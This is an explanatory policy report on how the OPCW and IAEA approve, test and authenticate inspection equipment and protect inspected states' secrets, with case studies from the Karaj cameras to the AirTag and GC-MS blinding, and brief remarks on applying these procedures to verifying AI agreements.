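# Approving and authenticating inspection equipment: OPCW and IAEA practice and its use for AI verification

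## What approval and authentication have to establish

International inspectors bring instruments such as cameras, radiation detectors, chemical analysers and seals. Approval is the decision by a competent body that inspectors may use a given type of equipment. Authentication is the inspectors' assurance that a particular device and its data are genuine and unaltered. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have procedures for both. The inspected state, on whose territory the inspection takes place, also makes its own checks. Verifying agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would require similar procedures, although as of December 2026 no international body verifies such agreements.

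### The cameras at Karaj

In June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack hit a workshop at Karaj, Iran, that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran blamed Israel and took down the four IAEA surveillance cameras there. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that Iran also suggested a foreign power might have hacked the cameras to carry out the attack. In December, the IAEA agreed to give Iran a camera to examine.

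The IAEA had suspicions too. Iran did not let it examine the removed cameras until 4 September, and one of them had no data storage unit. Iran's atomic energy organisation blamed the sabotage for the loss of the records. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the disappearance "very strange".

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) sets out the two sides' agreement of 15 December, under which Iranian security and judiciary officials would analyse a sample camera and its technical documentation on 19 December, with IAEA inspectors present. Iran announced that day that its technical inspections had begun, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021). The replacement cameras were installed by early January.

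Grossi had meanwhile shown journalists in Vienna a camera of the same kind. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran-style nuke monitoring camera* reports his assurances that nobody could attack the camera over a network, because it had no connection to one, and that any physical tampering would leave a trace. Neither assurance would help recover a missing recording. Evidence of tampering is mostly useful to the IAEA, which wants to know whether anyone has opened its camera, and does little for a state worried about what was inside the camera when it arrived. The lack of a network connection does bear on Iran's worry, but a suspicious security service will want to check it rather than take Grossi's word.

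### The two organisations

The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All its member states sit in the Conference of the States Parties, which elects an Executive Council of 41 members. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* page, the Council rotates its membership every two years and supervises the permanent staff, called the Secretariat. The Secretariat carries out the inspections and keeps custody of the equipment.

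The IAEA was founded in 1957 and is based in Vienna. It had 181 member states in December 2025, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. All of them meet once a year in a General Conference, but the 35-member Board of Governors matters most for inspections. It deals with compliance and can report a state to the UN Security Council. The IAEA also has a Secretariat of about 2,500 people.

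The IAEA's authority to inspect a given state rests on a safeguards agreement, which is binding and lets the IAEA check that the state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of these are what the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* calls "comprehensive" agreements, which cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. On 30 June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. By its own figures, it maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities and verified 26,000 seals in 2023. Most of those devices are usually in buildings that someone else controls, with no inspector in the room.

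### Four questions

"Can we trust this instrument?" is really several questions, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

Approval determines whether inspectors may use a type of equipment, regardless of the condition of any particular unit, and it has legal force. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the inspected state may not stop a team from bringing approved equipment that the Secretariat considers necessary, provided the items pass an identity check at the point of entry. Approval therefore lets headquarters settle in advance what inspectors would otherwise have to argue about on arrival.

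Performance testing establishes whether the equipment works. The OPCW's *List of Approved Inspection Equipment with Operational Requirements and Technical Specifications* (2010) requires suppliers to provide a performance-validation report. Most equipment must work between −25°C and 45°C, and must still work after a vibration test equivalent to travelling 400 kilometres in a military truck.

A device can pass every such test and still give false readings during an inspection. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to cause this in a gamma-ray detector used to check nuclear warheads. The inspected side, knowing when the measurement will take place, hides code in the detector's computer that duplicates a random tenth of the detections only during that window. It then presents a warhead with a tenth of the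 fissile material removed. If the count is proportional to the material, the result is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of what an intact warhead would give. Inspectors who tested the detector on a calibration source the day before would have found nothing wrong. As the paper describes it, testing detectors on calibration sources was most of what inspectors could do to check them under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia.

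Authentication establishes whether the equipment's data are genuine. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines authentication measures as those that assure it that information "actually comes from the particular equipment and is genuine". Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, divides the task in two. Inspectors need confidence that the hardware and software report accurately. They also need to know that the data came from the specified equipment, within the designated time window, and that nobody altered them afterwards. The time window matters because someone could pass off yesterday's authentic picture of a full storage hall as today's.

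**Is it harmless to the inspected state?** The arms-control literature calls this check certification, or host certification, because the "host" is the state on whose premises the measurement takes place. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, defines it as the process by which the host gains confidence that equipment is safe in its facilities and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. Several of the host's offices have a say, since different people are responsible for facility safety, physical security and information security.

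According to Brotz, host certification and authentication apply the same test, which is whether the equipment does what the parties agreed and nothing else. The second part is harder to establish. Anyone can watch a camera take a picture, but ruling out a hidden transmitter requires looking everywhere one might be.

The two sides' checks also interfere with each other. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, note that each side typically wants to be the last to have access to the device. The host has the most to gain from altering the device, but may need to open it to certify it properly, perhaps with no inspector watching. Vavrek and colleagues call this "a prime opportunity for tampering".

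According to MacArthur and colleagues, one restraint on hosts abusing their position is that most arms treaties are reciprocal, so the host at one visit will be the inspecting side at the next. That restraint is much weaker at the OPCW and the IAEA, where an international Secretariat does the inspecting and states do not inspect it in return.

### The same words with different meanings

The OPCW and the IAEA use "authentication" to mean different things. Under the convention's Verification Annex, the OPCW Secretariat attaches "documents and devices" to each item to authenticate its designation and approval, and the inspected state may exclude an item that lacks them. This authentication reassures the state, whereas authentication in IAEA and arms-control usage reassures the inspectors about the device and its data.

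"Certified" has the same problem. Part I of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines approved equipment as equipment certified by the OPCW Secretariat, so the inspecting organisation certifies it, not the host. "Host" can also mislead, because the convention defines a "Host State" as one whose territory contains a facility belonging to another state. Computer scientists mostly use "authentication" to mean checking a user's identity.

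The IAEA has two further terms of its own, validation and authorisation. Validation is its process for establishing that equipment has the required design features and works safely and securely. Authorisation then establishes that the equipment serves its purpose in inspections.

| Question | Term | Nearest OPCW wording | Nearest IAEA wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| May inspectors use this type of device? | Approval | Approval of the list by the Conference | Equipment authorization |
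| Does it work? | Performance testing | Performance validation | Equipment validation, then authorization |
| Are its data genuine? | Authentication | Protection against unauthorized alteration; anti-tampering features | Authentication measures; tamper indication |
| Is it harmless to the inspected state? | Host certification | Inspection at the point of entry; familiarisation | Partly equipment validation, which covers safe operation |

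Familiarisation, in the last row, is the right of OPCW member states to examine approved equipment before inspectors use it on their territory. The IAEA's entry in that row, validation, is the weakest match in the table. Validation is the IAEA's check on its own equipment, so a state that distrusts the IAEA, as Iran did, gains little from it.

### Hash, digital signature and seal

Three tools come up again and again in authentication, and each has a gap that the others do not fully close.

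A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash as the first. Inspectors can therefore check the software on a device against a trusted "golden copy" by comparing the two hashes.

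A hash comparison covers only the files that were hashed. In the demonstration by Vavrek and colleagues, the attack code left the detector's own programs untouched and replaced functions in a widely used software library that those programs call, so a hash of the programs would still have matched. The comparison can also fail if the suspect device computes the hash itself, because altered software can return the expected string.

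A digital signature ties data to a device. The device holds a secret number, the private key, and computes the signature from this key and a hash of the data. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those data. Signed data stay readable unless someone also encrypts them, so signing alone can suit an inspected state that wants to see what leaves its territory.

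Authentication by digital signature depends on the private key staying secret. The IAEA calls the parts of a device that hold such secrets "security critical components". If someone compromises one of them, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the device's data or rely on that data to draw conclusions. A valid signature also does not guarantee that the data is true. For example, a camera facing a large photograph of a storage hall will sign its image of the photograph.

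A seal is a physical device that joins the moving parts of a container or cabinet, such as a lid and a body, so that nobody can get inside without opening the seal or breaking the container. A determined person with bolt cutters can get through most seals, but unlike a lock, a seal is meant to show inspectors that this has happened. The IAEA uses two kinds. Passive seals have no electronics, and inspectors recognise each one by its number and by unique patterns or markings on its body. Active seals run on a battery, monitor a loop (of fibre-optic cable, for example), and log every opening and closing.

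To verify a seal, inspectors have to examine the seal, how it was attached, and the container, since someone could cut through the container and leave the seal intact. A broken seal doesn't necessarily mean that someone removed material, because people also break seals by accident and in emergencies. In IAEA practice, inspectors settle the question by measuring the nuclear material again.

### Who decides

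The OPCW and the IAEA differ most in who answers the first question. At the OPCW, the member states answer it through the Conference, which considers and approves a list of equipment prepared by the Secretariat. The list is public, includes specifications, and ranges from gas chromatographs to duct tape and sun hats.

The IAEA Secretariat mostly authorises devices itself. Under the IAEA's definitions, validation and authorisation are both IAEA processes, and authorisation includes the device's security review. The definitions include no vote by member states. They come from a glossary that, according to its foreword, has no legal status, whereas the OPCW's rules are in a treaty annex. MacArthur and colleagues describe most IAEA inspections as "inspector-driven", meaning that the inspecting side designs, builds and authenticates the instrument, and the host then has an opportunity to certify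 it.

The contrast between the OPCW and the IAEA is real but easy to overstate. OPCW members vote on kinds of equipment and their specifications, but the Secretariat chooses the models. In April 2026 the Secretariat announced in the OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2026) that it had bought Apple AirTags under the existing entry for satellite positioning on the list of approved equipment, and that it planned to start using them 30 days later. Iran had no vote on the IAEA's camera, but its officials still got to look at one before the replacements were installed. However, Iran had to bargain for that access during a crisis, whereas an OPCW member can check an item against a published description.

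Verifying an AI agreement would raise the same four questions, because inspectors might have to rely on attestation, a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. The chip would be in a data centre that the inspected state controls and whose secrets it wants to keep. Neither side could answer the questions by looking inside the chip, because its features are too small for complete physical inspection at present. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes the same limit for digital equipment in warhead verification.

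## How the OPCW puts an instrument on its approved list

The Secretariat prepares the OPCW's list of approved equipment and the Conference approves it, under rules in paragraphs 27 to 29 of Part II of the Verification Annex. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site carries these paragraphs in full. Paragraph 27 also requires the Secretariat to update the list "as appropriate" and to take account of safety at every type of facility where inspectors are likely to use the equipment.

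Paragraph 28 requires the Secretariat to calibrate the individual items, protect them against unauthorised alteration and approve them. "Approved" can therefore refer either to a kind of equipment, which the Conference approves, or to a particular item, such as a camera, which the Secretariat approves. The same paragraph requires the Secretariat to choose, as far as possible, equipment designed for the specific kind of inspection, yet it has bought GoPros and Apple trackers.

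Paragraph 29 covers the identity check at the point of entry and lets the inspected state exclude an item that does not match its approved description, so the exact wording of the list matters. If inspectors need something the Secretariat does not own, paragraph 30 lets them ask to use equipment already on the site, and the state must agree "to the extent it can". This is a weak substitute because the state would then control the instrument as well as the building.

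The annex contains no procedure for changing the list. The Conference adopted the first list on 23 May 1997, less than a month after the convention entered into force. Member states then took more than five years to agree on a procedure for adding to it.

### Finding the right route

Two Conference decisions filled the gap. The first, of 11 October 2002, covers additions to the list. The other is the OPCW's *Procedures for Revising the Technical Specifications for Approved Equipment* (2003). Together with the Secretariat's own practice, they come down to two questions about any piece of equipment that the Secretariat wants to use:

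1. Does the list have an entry for this kind of thing? If not, the Conference has to add one.
2. Does the model meet the specification under that entry? If not, the Secretariat has to buy something else or get the Executive Council to revise the specification.

A model that passes both tests needs only a notice to member states. The Secretariat then starts using it 30 days later.

| The equipment is | Who decides | Steps | Example |
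|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of item with no entry | Conference | Proposal, comments from member states, Council recommendation, Conference decision, notice | Temperature logger: proposed October 2003, usable from March 2005 |
| A model outside the existing specification | Executive Council | Draft specification, 60 days for comments, Council decision, notice | Digital instant camera: proposed October 1998, usable from December 2009 |
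| A model within the existing specification | Secretariat | Notice, then 30 days | Apple AirTag and three other items: notice of 16 April 2026, usable from 16 May |

To revise a specification, the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, drafts the new version and explains its technical benefits. Member states have 60 days to review the draft and comment. The draft and the results of that review then go to the Council. Once the Council approves the draft, the Secretariat may buy only equipment that complies with it. If the Council does not approve an item, informal consultations follow.

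The 2003 decision also requires specifications to describe equipment that member states can buy commercially. A government worried about an instrument can therefore, at least in principle, buy one and take it apart without asking the OPCW for anything.

The draft procedure dated from February 2002. The OPCW's *Report of the Committee of the Whole* (2002) shows that by October delegations had agreed on the first two paragraphs but not on the wording of the third. They agreed in principle that member states should be able to review and comment on specifications and that the Council should keep its role in decisions. The Council approved the procedure for provisional use in December 2002, and the Conference gave its final approval on 22 October 2003.

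### A new kind of item: the temperature logger

Twelve days before that approval, the Director-General proposed adding a small battery-powered temperature recorder to the list. The OPCW's *Item Recommended for Inclusion on the List of Approved Equipment* (2004) describes the proposal.

Inspectors carry medical kits with drugs that heat or cold can spoil. Without a temperature record, staff had to assume that some of the drugs had spoiled and throw them away. Inspectors also ship chemical samples to laboratories, and a sample that gets too hot or too cold can give an invalid analysis. The temperature logger had to measure from −30°C to +50°C, to within half a degree, and store at least 30 days of readings taken every five minutes. The Secretariat wanted ten loggers, at about €200 each. It explained why it had rejected alternatives such as insulating the kits, which would have made them bulkier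 to ship.

The instrument measures the inside of the OPCW's own boxes, so it should pose little threat. The Secretariat invited comments and received no negative ones. The Council recommended approval on 23 March 2004, but the Conference did not approve the instrument until its next annual session eight months later, on 30 November.

Even then, inspectors could not use it, because the Secretariat still had to choose a model and notify member states. The OPCW sent the notice on 2 February 2005, naming the Tinytag Plus logger. The OPCW's *Information for Familiarisation Purposes for National Authorities of States Parties* (2016), a consolidated list of everything the Secretariat had bought, says the device became "legally deployable" on 2 March 2005. That is 28 days after the notice, not 30, apparently because the period was counted as a calendar month. The process took almost 17 months from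 proposal to first lawful use, for about €2,000 worth of equipment.

When the Secretariat changed to a different logger in 2011, it only had to send a notice on 17 February and wait until 19 March, because the earlier effort had already put the entry on the list.

### A revised specification: the digital camera

In October 1998 the OPCW Secretariat asked for permission to use digital cameras. The request is in *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998), which a task force of Secretariat staff put together after the first year or so of inspections.

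Inspectors were then using Polaroid instant cameras and 35 mm film. The task force noted that an instant camera is hard to put in a protective bag, so in a contaminated area both the camera and its photographs become contaminated. A 35 mm camera can go under a cover, but somebody has to develop the film, at some cost and some risk to confidentiality. A digital camera works from inside a bag, and inspectors can print the pictures on the spot.

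The Council approved a specification covering digital cameras on 14 October 2008. A camera must have at least 5 megapixels and a removable memory card, and must retain no data once the card is removed. On 20 November 2009, the Secretariat notified member states of a Canon Ixus with a waterproof case and a small printer. Inspectors could use it from 20 December.

The member states were only partly responsible for those eleven years. The Council's decision of October 2008 also revised the specification for protective gloves, and the OPCW sent out the notice for new gloves within two months because the old type was no longer on the market. The camera notice took 13 months, even though the Council had already agreed. The 60-day comment procedure also did not exist when the Secretariat first asked.

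Between March 2004 and July 2009, the Council revised specifications at least six times, mostly for the gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, the OPCW's main instrument for identifying chemicals on site, and for the kits that go with it. The OPCW's *Summary of the Fifty-Third Session of the Executive Council* (2008) records one of these revisions, which covered three items, including the kit for collecting samples. In the notice that followed that December, the Secretariat said the purpose of its new air-sampling kit was "to provide the OPCW with air-sampling capability". Inspectors gained this ability through a change to the specification of an item already on the list, so the Conference did not have to add an entry.

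### A new model: 30 days' notice

The OPCW introduces most equipment by notice alone. Its *Information for National Authorities of States Parties on Approved Inspection Equipment* (2020), a later consolidated list, cites 47 such notices between July 1998 and October 2019, 25 of them since the start of 2011. From 1997 to the end of 2008, the Conference added only one kind of item to the list, the temperature logger.

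The wording barely changes from one notice to the next. The Secretariat announces that it has bought some items that conform to the approved specifications and intends to start using them in 30 days, and it tells any government that wants to see them which official to contact. An annex gives the model, the supplier and the entry on the list.

The Secretariat appears to have chosen the 30-day period itself. When the Conference approved the list, it asked only that states get access to equipment in "a sufficient amount of time" before its use on their territory. At first, the interval between notification and permitted deployment varied a lot. Sony camcorders notified on 16 July 1998 became deployable on 1 September, 47 days later, while a Dell laptop notified on 18 March 1999 became deployable after four days. From late 1999, the interval settled at about a month.

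The Secretariat also sends notices for small changes. In August 2025 it sent new notices for a Lenovo laptop, because of a "slight change of appearance", and for a decontamination lotion, because it came from a new supplier. These notices help because officials at a point of entry check items against a description, and they could object to a laptop that looks different from the one in the paperwork.

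In other respects the Secretariat interprets the list broadly. Its consolidated lists include two tablet computers as components of the camcorder entry. They put a thermal camera under "night-vision scope", although that specification describes a device that works by starlight or other ambient light. They also put a full-size digital Canon under "instant camera", presumably because the entry for 35 mm cameras still requires film. Permanent markers are on the approved list too, but the Secretariat has never notified anyone about them because it considers them stationery.

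The OPCW's notice of 16 April 2026 listed a hand magnifier, a head torch for explosive atmospheres, a 95-litre Helly Hansen trolley bag and an Apple AirTag. The trolley bag was listed under "shoulder bag", and the magnifier enlarges five times, where the specification asks for more than five. Governments are unlikely to object to either discrepancy, but the AirTag is a harder case.

### Twelve years for duct tape

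The head torch came in under the entry for a miner's lamp, which had itself taken 12 years to get onto the list.

In its 1998 paper, the Secretariat proposed 19 new kinds of item and revisions to old ones. The new items included duct tape, which inspectors use to seal the gap between their gloves and protective suits to keep out liquid or vapour from a chemical weapon. The specification was a roll of impregnated cloth tape about 5 cm wide. The Secretariat also asked for a wide-brimmed, mildew-resistant sun hat because inspectors had no approved head protection from the sun.

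The Secretariat submitted the sun hat and the duct tape again in April 1999, this time to the Council. The Conference finally approved them on 30 November 2010, in the revised list that is still in force. The OPCW's 2010 decision notes that each item "was never approved", and adds that the duct tape "still needs to be approved" for taping suits. Neither entry includes a reason for the delay. The lack of an agreed procedure before October 2002 may explain some of it, but hardly the eight years after that, during which the temperature logger was approved in less than 17 months.

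Only four of the 19 items have their own entries in the 2010 list: the tape, the hat, the miner's lamp and a compressor for filling air cylinders. A fifth, an acoustic coupler that connects communications equipment to a telephone line through the handset, was added as a component of two items already on the list, the portable fax machine and the secure telephone. The Secretariat had asked for a coupler in 1998 and notified member states of one in March 2010. It became deployable on 30 April, seven months before the duct tape was approved as a type of item.

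Two of the more ambitious proposals are missing from the 2010 list. One was a closed-circuit television (CCTV) system for monitoring sites, with cameras that could turn through 360 degrees and storage for at least a month of video. It was to be completely separate from the state's own cameras and have no link to OPCW headquarters. The other was a tracking system that would report the location, movement and status of items relevant to the convention, if necessary by satellite to headquarters. It had to encrypt its data, detect attempts at tampering and give positions to within 25 metres.

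The Secretariat wanted both in order to make verification cheaper, particularly at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Member states did not oppose the general idea. In October 2002 the Committee of the Whole recommended that the Conference ask for proposals on "more substantial use of monitoring equipment" at storage and destruction sites. But in 2010 neither system was on the approved list. The 2010 decision lists approved items and does not explain omissions.

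### The 2010 revision and since

In April 2008, member states complained about this kind of delay at the convention's Second Review Conference, a special session to assess how the treaty is working. They asked the Secretariat to review the 1997 requirements, which led to the 2010 list, and stressed that the list should be one "that can be adjusted promptly as items become obsolete".

The Secretariat consulted the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board and sent the Council a proposal on 29 March 2010. Several member states sent comments and amendments, which the Secretariat worked into a correction dated 17 September. The Council made its recommendation on 6 October, and the Conference adopted the list on 30 November. The Secretariat's preparation took most of the 23 months between the request and the proposal, and the states' part took the eight months after that.

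Besides the four items left over from 1998, the Conference added a hand-held satellite telephone for use in remote areas. It also changed the camcorder entry to allow digital recording. The Secretariat's earlier camcorders had used Hi8 tape, and the first digital one became deployable in November 2011.

No newer list seems to have replaced this one. The OPCW cited the 2010 decision in its notices of October 2023, April 2024 and April 2026. In the notices of April 2025, August 2025 and April 2026, the column for "approved changes to the technical specifications" reads "N/A" for every item, so none of that equipment depended on a new decision by the Council. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue, *OPCW institutional documents*, has 25 entries from mid-September to early November 2026, none of them an equipment notice or decision. The catalogue is incomplete, so this is only weak evidence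 that nothing has changed.

The OPCW's approved list dates from 2010, so it has to be interpreted very broadly to cover the equipment of 2026, and this is done through the 30-day notice.

### The AirTag under the GPS entry

The Secretariat put the AirTag under entry 1 of the general inspection equipment, "Global Positioning System (GPS)". It described the device as "GPS tracking equipment" and noted that it was new to the entry. According to the 2020 list, the entry had until then held three ordinary receivers, one from Trimble and two from Garmin. Inspectors read the coordinates off such a receiver's screen to confirm that the team is at the right site.

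An AirTag is a coin-sized tracker that Apple sells for finding lost keys and luggage. It broadcasts a short-range radio signal and has no GPS receiver. Nearby Apple devices pick up the signal and send their own location to Apple's network, where the tag's owner can look it up.

The 2010 specification is a bad match for this:

| Requirement for GPS equipment | AirTag |
|---|---|
| Must be "incapable of emitting signals" | Works by emitting a radio signal |
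| Must not be capable of interfacing with other equipment | Depends on nearby Apple devices and its owner's phone |
| Must give an accurate reading at any location, at least 18 hours a day | Gives a position only where Apple devices are around to report it |

In its notice, the Secretariat does not explain how the device fits. It also does not specify what inspectors will attach the tags to, which an inspected state would want to know. A tag inside a case of the OPCW's own instruments mostly shows where that equipment is, but a tag on a drum of chemicals, or one left in an inspector's pocket during a tour of a military site, could record information that the state never agreed to disclose.

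The Secretariat had other entries to choose from. A year earlier, in April 2025, the OPCW notified member states of two satellite trackers, an ACR Bivy and a Garmin InReach Mini 2, and listed both under "hand-held satellite telephone". Satellite telephones transmit, so a tracker listed there does not contradict its entry in this respect.

Taken literally, the GPS requirements exclude the AirTag, and a revision by the Council may not have been enough to allow it. The 2003 decision lets the Council revise technical specifications, which have to accord with the operational requirements, but the ban on emitting signals is in the part of the GPS entry headed "general operational requirements". On a strict reading, only the Conference could drop the ban. The Conference could also have created a separate entry for trackers, which is roughly what the Secretariat had asked for in 1998, when it proposed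 encryption and tamper detection as conditions. The GPS entry contains neither condition for trackers, because it was written for a receiver that sends nothing.

The AirTag example shows that the Secretariat alone judges whether a model fits before it sends out the notice, though not that the device is dangerous or that any state objects to it. A government that disagrees with the Secretariat's judgment has 30 days to come and examine the device, and can later exclude it at the point of entry if it does not match the description. A dispute at that later stage is between one state and a newly arrived inspection team.

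### Why a state might want the slow route

States have reason to contest an instrument's approval because they generally have to let approved equipment in when they are inspected, although they can still negotiate restrictions for safety or confidentiality. A cautious government will therefore want to comment early, while it can still shape the specification, and will want enough time for its specialists to work out what the instrument might reveal. Sixty days is a short time for that if the instrument is complicated and the government must also consult its chemical industry.

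States also have a financial reason. The preamble to the 2003 decision includes a clause against discarding equipment before the end of its useful life, unless it can no longer do its job or newer technology would make inspections more cost-effective. Governments pay for the OPCW, and some of them evidently did not want every new specification to require new purchases.

Approval needs to be fast partly for inspectors' safety, as the duct tape shows, and partly because manufacturers discontinue products. In the same December 2008 notice as the new gloves, the Secretariat replaced a GPS receiver that had been in service since 1997 and a bag that it could no longer buy. If the Conference had to vote on replacing a discontinued bag, inspectors would wait a long time for a new one.

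Delay can also hurt the inspected state. Part of the 1998 argument for digital cameras was that developing film carried "risks to confidentiality". While the specification went unrevised, inspected states were left with the less private technology. A government that blocks new equipment simply because it is unfamiliar may therefore protect its secrets less well.

The real weakness of the OPCW's arrangement, I would have thought, is hard to find in any of these arguments.

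The approval route depends on the wording of old entries on the list, not on how much an instrument could reveal. A logger that records the temperature inside the OPCW's own boxes had no entry, so the Conference had to approve it, and the process took almost 17 months. A tracker that broadcasts its presence to every iPhone in range fell under an existing entry, so the process took 30 days.

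## Writing a specification that limits what an instrument can reveal

How much an instrument can reveal doesn't affect its route to approval, but the specifications do address it. The OPCW's 2010 list gives common requirements for all equipment in Annex 2, followed by requirements for each item. A calculator must not be programmable, which an official can check quickly. The gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer (GC-MS) is much harder to restrict, because its ability to identify chemicals would be as useful to a company's competitors as it is to inspectors.

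### Rules for all equipment

Annex 2, as the OPCW adopted it, requires analytical instruments to identify and record the chemicals that matter to the inspection and suppress everything else. They must also be able to report only whether a scheduled chemical is present. The convention lists these chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, other chemical weapons and their close relatives. Schedules 2 and 3 contain other toxic chemicals and ingredients for chemical weapons, many with ordinary industrial uses.

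Both abilities must be "verifiable in the inspection at the point of entry", so the inspected state does not have to take them on trust. The annex does not describe a test, but officials could ask the team to run a mixture of one scheduled chemical and one harmless one to see whether only the scheduled one appears on the screen. That would show that the suppression works at the airport, but software that changed its behaviour later would also pass, like the attack code in the demonstration by Vavrek and colleagues, which was active only during the real measurement.

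The same minimum requirements apply "where possible" to equipment that does not analyse chemicals. Locks or seals to protect against tampering are necessary only "when applicable". Both phrases give the Secretariat a lot of discretion.

Annex 2 is far more precise about transport. Equipment must still work after a 30-centimetre drop onto a hard surface, after heavy rain in an 18-metre-per-second wind, and after a simulated airliner climb to 11,700 metres at −50°C. A sceptical government with the right test chambers could repeat any of these tests.

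Exact numbers can still contradict each other. In Annex 2, the operating range for GC-MS instruments is 5 to 30°C, but the instrument's own entry requires 10 to 35°C. According to a footnote, the OPCW's current model, made by the American company Agilent, works in the second range. The OPCW apparently based that requirement on a machine it already owned.

### What the instrument measures

A GC-MS is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. In the chromatograph, a stream of gas carries the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and different chemicals take different times to come out. The OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012), a presentation for an open day, compares this to sorting coins into stacks by size and weight. The more of a chemical there is, the bigger its peak on the resulting chart.

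The mass spectrometer then uses an electron beam to break each chemical's molecules into charged fragments, which it sorts by mass. The resulting pattern, called a mass spectrum, is much like a fingerprint. In the OPCW's example, the insecticide malathion, which has a molecular mass of 330, came out of the tube after 20.7 minutes and produced fragments with masses including 125 and 173.

A sample from a chemical plant usually contains more than the product. It may include raw materials, solvents, by-products and traces of catalyst, and the sizes of the peaks give some idea of the proportions. Someone who knows the industry could work back from these towards the recipe.

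Good software makes the problem worse. AMDIS, a program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates chemicals whose signals overlap. In an example from NIST, it extracted 341 components from one run, typically ones too small for the user to notice. NIST designed AMDIS to work without an analyst's input so that it could find chemical weapons in a plant's process stream without exposing business secrets to whoever runs it.

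### The controls on a GC-MS

The instrument identifies a chemical by comparing its spectrum with a library of known spectra, so it cannot identify a chemical missing from the library. The 2010 specification therefore limits the libraries to chemicals relevant to the convention and requires that they can be narrowed further for a particular inspection.

The spectra come from the OPCW Central Analytical Database. Experts in a Validation Group evaluate each spectrum and propose the valid ones to the Director-General, who asks the Executive Council to approve them (OPCW, 2024). Member states therefore control the contents of the library much more closely than the choice of a camera or a tracker. But "relevant" covers more than the scheduled chemicals. The Validation Group's report also recommended some non-scheduled chemicals for the database (OPCW, 2018), so a company expecting a search for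 scheduled chemicals alone would want to know which part of the database is on the machine.

The specification also requires the data system to work with "dual-mode" software for what the OPCW calls blinding. A chapter by Stefan Mogl, then at the OPCW, in Mesilaakso's *Chemical Weapons Convention Chemicals Analysis* (2005) describes how this worked. The OPCW modified the instrument's operating software to run in either an open or a blinded mode. AMDIS has a separate filter with several security levels, which reveal progressively less. Inspectors can use either restriction or both.

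The hardware must cover masses from 10 to 500, but software can also narrow that range and reduce the instrument's sensitivity for a particular inspection. The OPCW can therefore use the same instrument at a commercial plant and at the site of a suspected chemical attack, but confidentiality at the plant depends heavily on software.

The storage rules give the inspected state some protection if the software fails. The parts that record, store and compare data must be separable from the parts that run the instrument. Inspectors can then take the instrument home and leave the data at the site, in the joint custody of the Secretariat and the inspected state. Mogl writes that the OPCW ran its instrument from a removable hard disk for this reason.

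The specification forbids hidden data storage, in hardware or software, but gives no method for finding it. The OPCW's October 2025 equipment list shows that the GC-MS computers are commercial HP laptops. A laptop has memory in several components besides its disk, and removing the disk does not erase that memory.

The Secretariat must also independently certify each program it adapts for an inspection, and the software and hardware must be easy to compare with a verified original. In Mogl's time, the OPCW's laboratory tested every instrument before it left, and the Secretariat's internal oversight office issued a certificate.

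Comparing hashes could quickly confirm that a laptop holds the Secretariat's version of the software, but not that this version is free of hidden functions. A suspicious government would also have to examine the Secretariat's version itself. Some governments may have particular reason to do so because, according to NIST's *AMDIS* page, the US Department of Defense supported the program's development through its Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

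### One sample in open and blinded mode

Suppose inspectors visit a plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical and want to check that it makes no other scheduled chemical. Plant staff take a sample of waste from a reactor, following the plant's own safety rules, which *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014) describes as the usual practice.

The inspectors split the sample into eight portions. According to a poster by the OPCW Laboratory, one goes to the inspected state, two are for analysis on site, and five are kept in reserve in case outside laboratories need them. An analyst then extracts the chemicals, often into a solvent such as dichloromethane, and the instrument takes in about a microlitre.

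In open mode, the analyst sees the whole chart, with a peak for each chemical the instrument has separated. The analyst can view the spectrum of any peak and search for a match in general libraries of spectra. If the waste contains an unusual catalyst, the analyst may well identify it.

In blinded mode, the same machine analyses the sample, but the software searches only the extract from the OPCW's database and displays only information relevant to whether scheduled chemicals are present. If none are present, the analyst should learn nothing about the catalyst. Whatever the instrument has recorded can stay behind on the disk.

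The OPCW has used both modes at real plants. Between September 2006 and March 2008 it carried out 13 trial inspections with sampling at Schedule 2 sites, each in a different country. The OPCW (2008) concluded that it could analyse samples effectively under a wide variety of conditions. Forman and Gregg counted 68 such missions up to July 2014.

The configuration determines the mode, so officials have to check what the instrument is running as well as what equipment is in the boxes. According to NIST (2013), every mission that does chemical analysis also carries NIST's general library in case the inspectors need it. This seems to conflict with the rule that the instrument contain only limited libraries, unless the general library stays off the instrument until both sides agree to use it.

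In 2014, some instruments had no working blinded mode. Forman and Gregg list four that were "not set to work in restricted mode": two infrared instruments, a hand-held device that identifies chemicals with a laser, and a portable GC-MS called the Hapsite. The OPCW's 2025 list includes the Hapsite under its GC-MS entry as usable since January 2014, although that entry requires compatibility with the blinding software. Perhaps nobody had configured the Hapsite for blinded use at the time, and someone has since.

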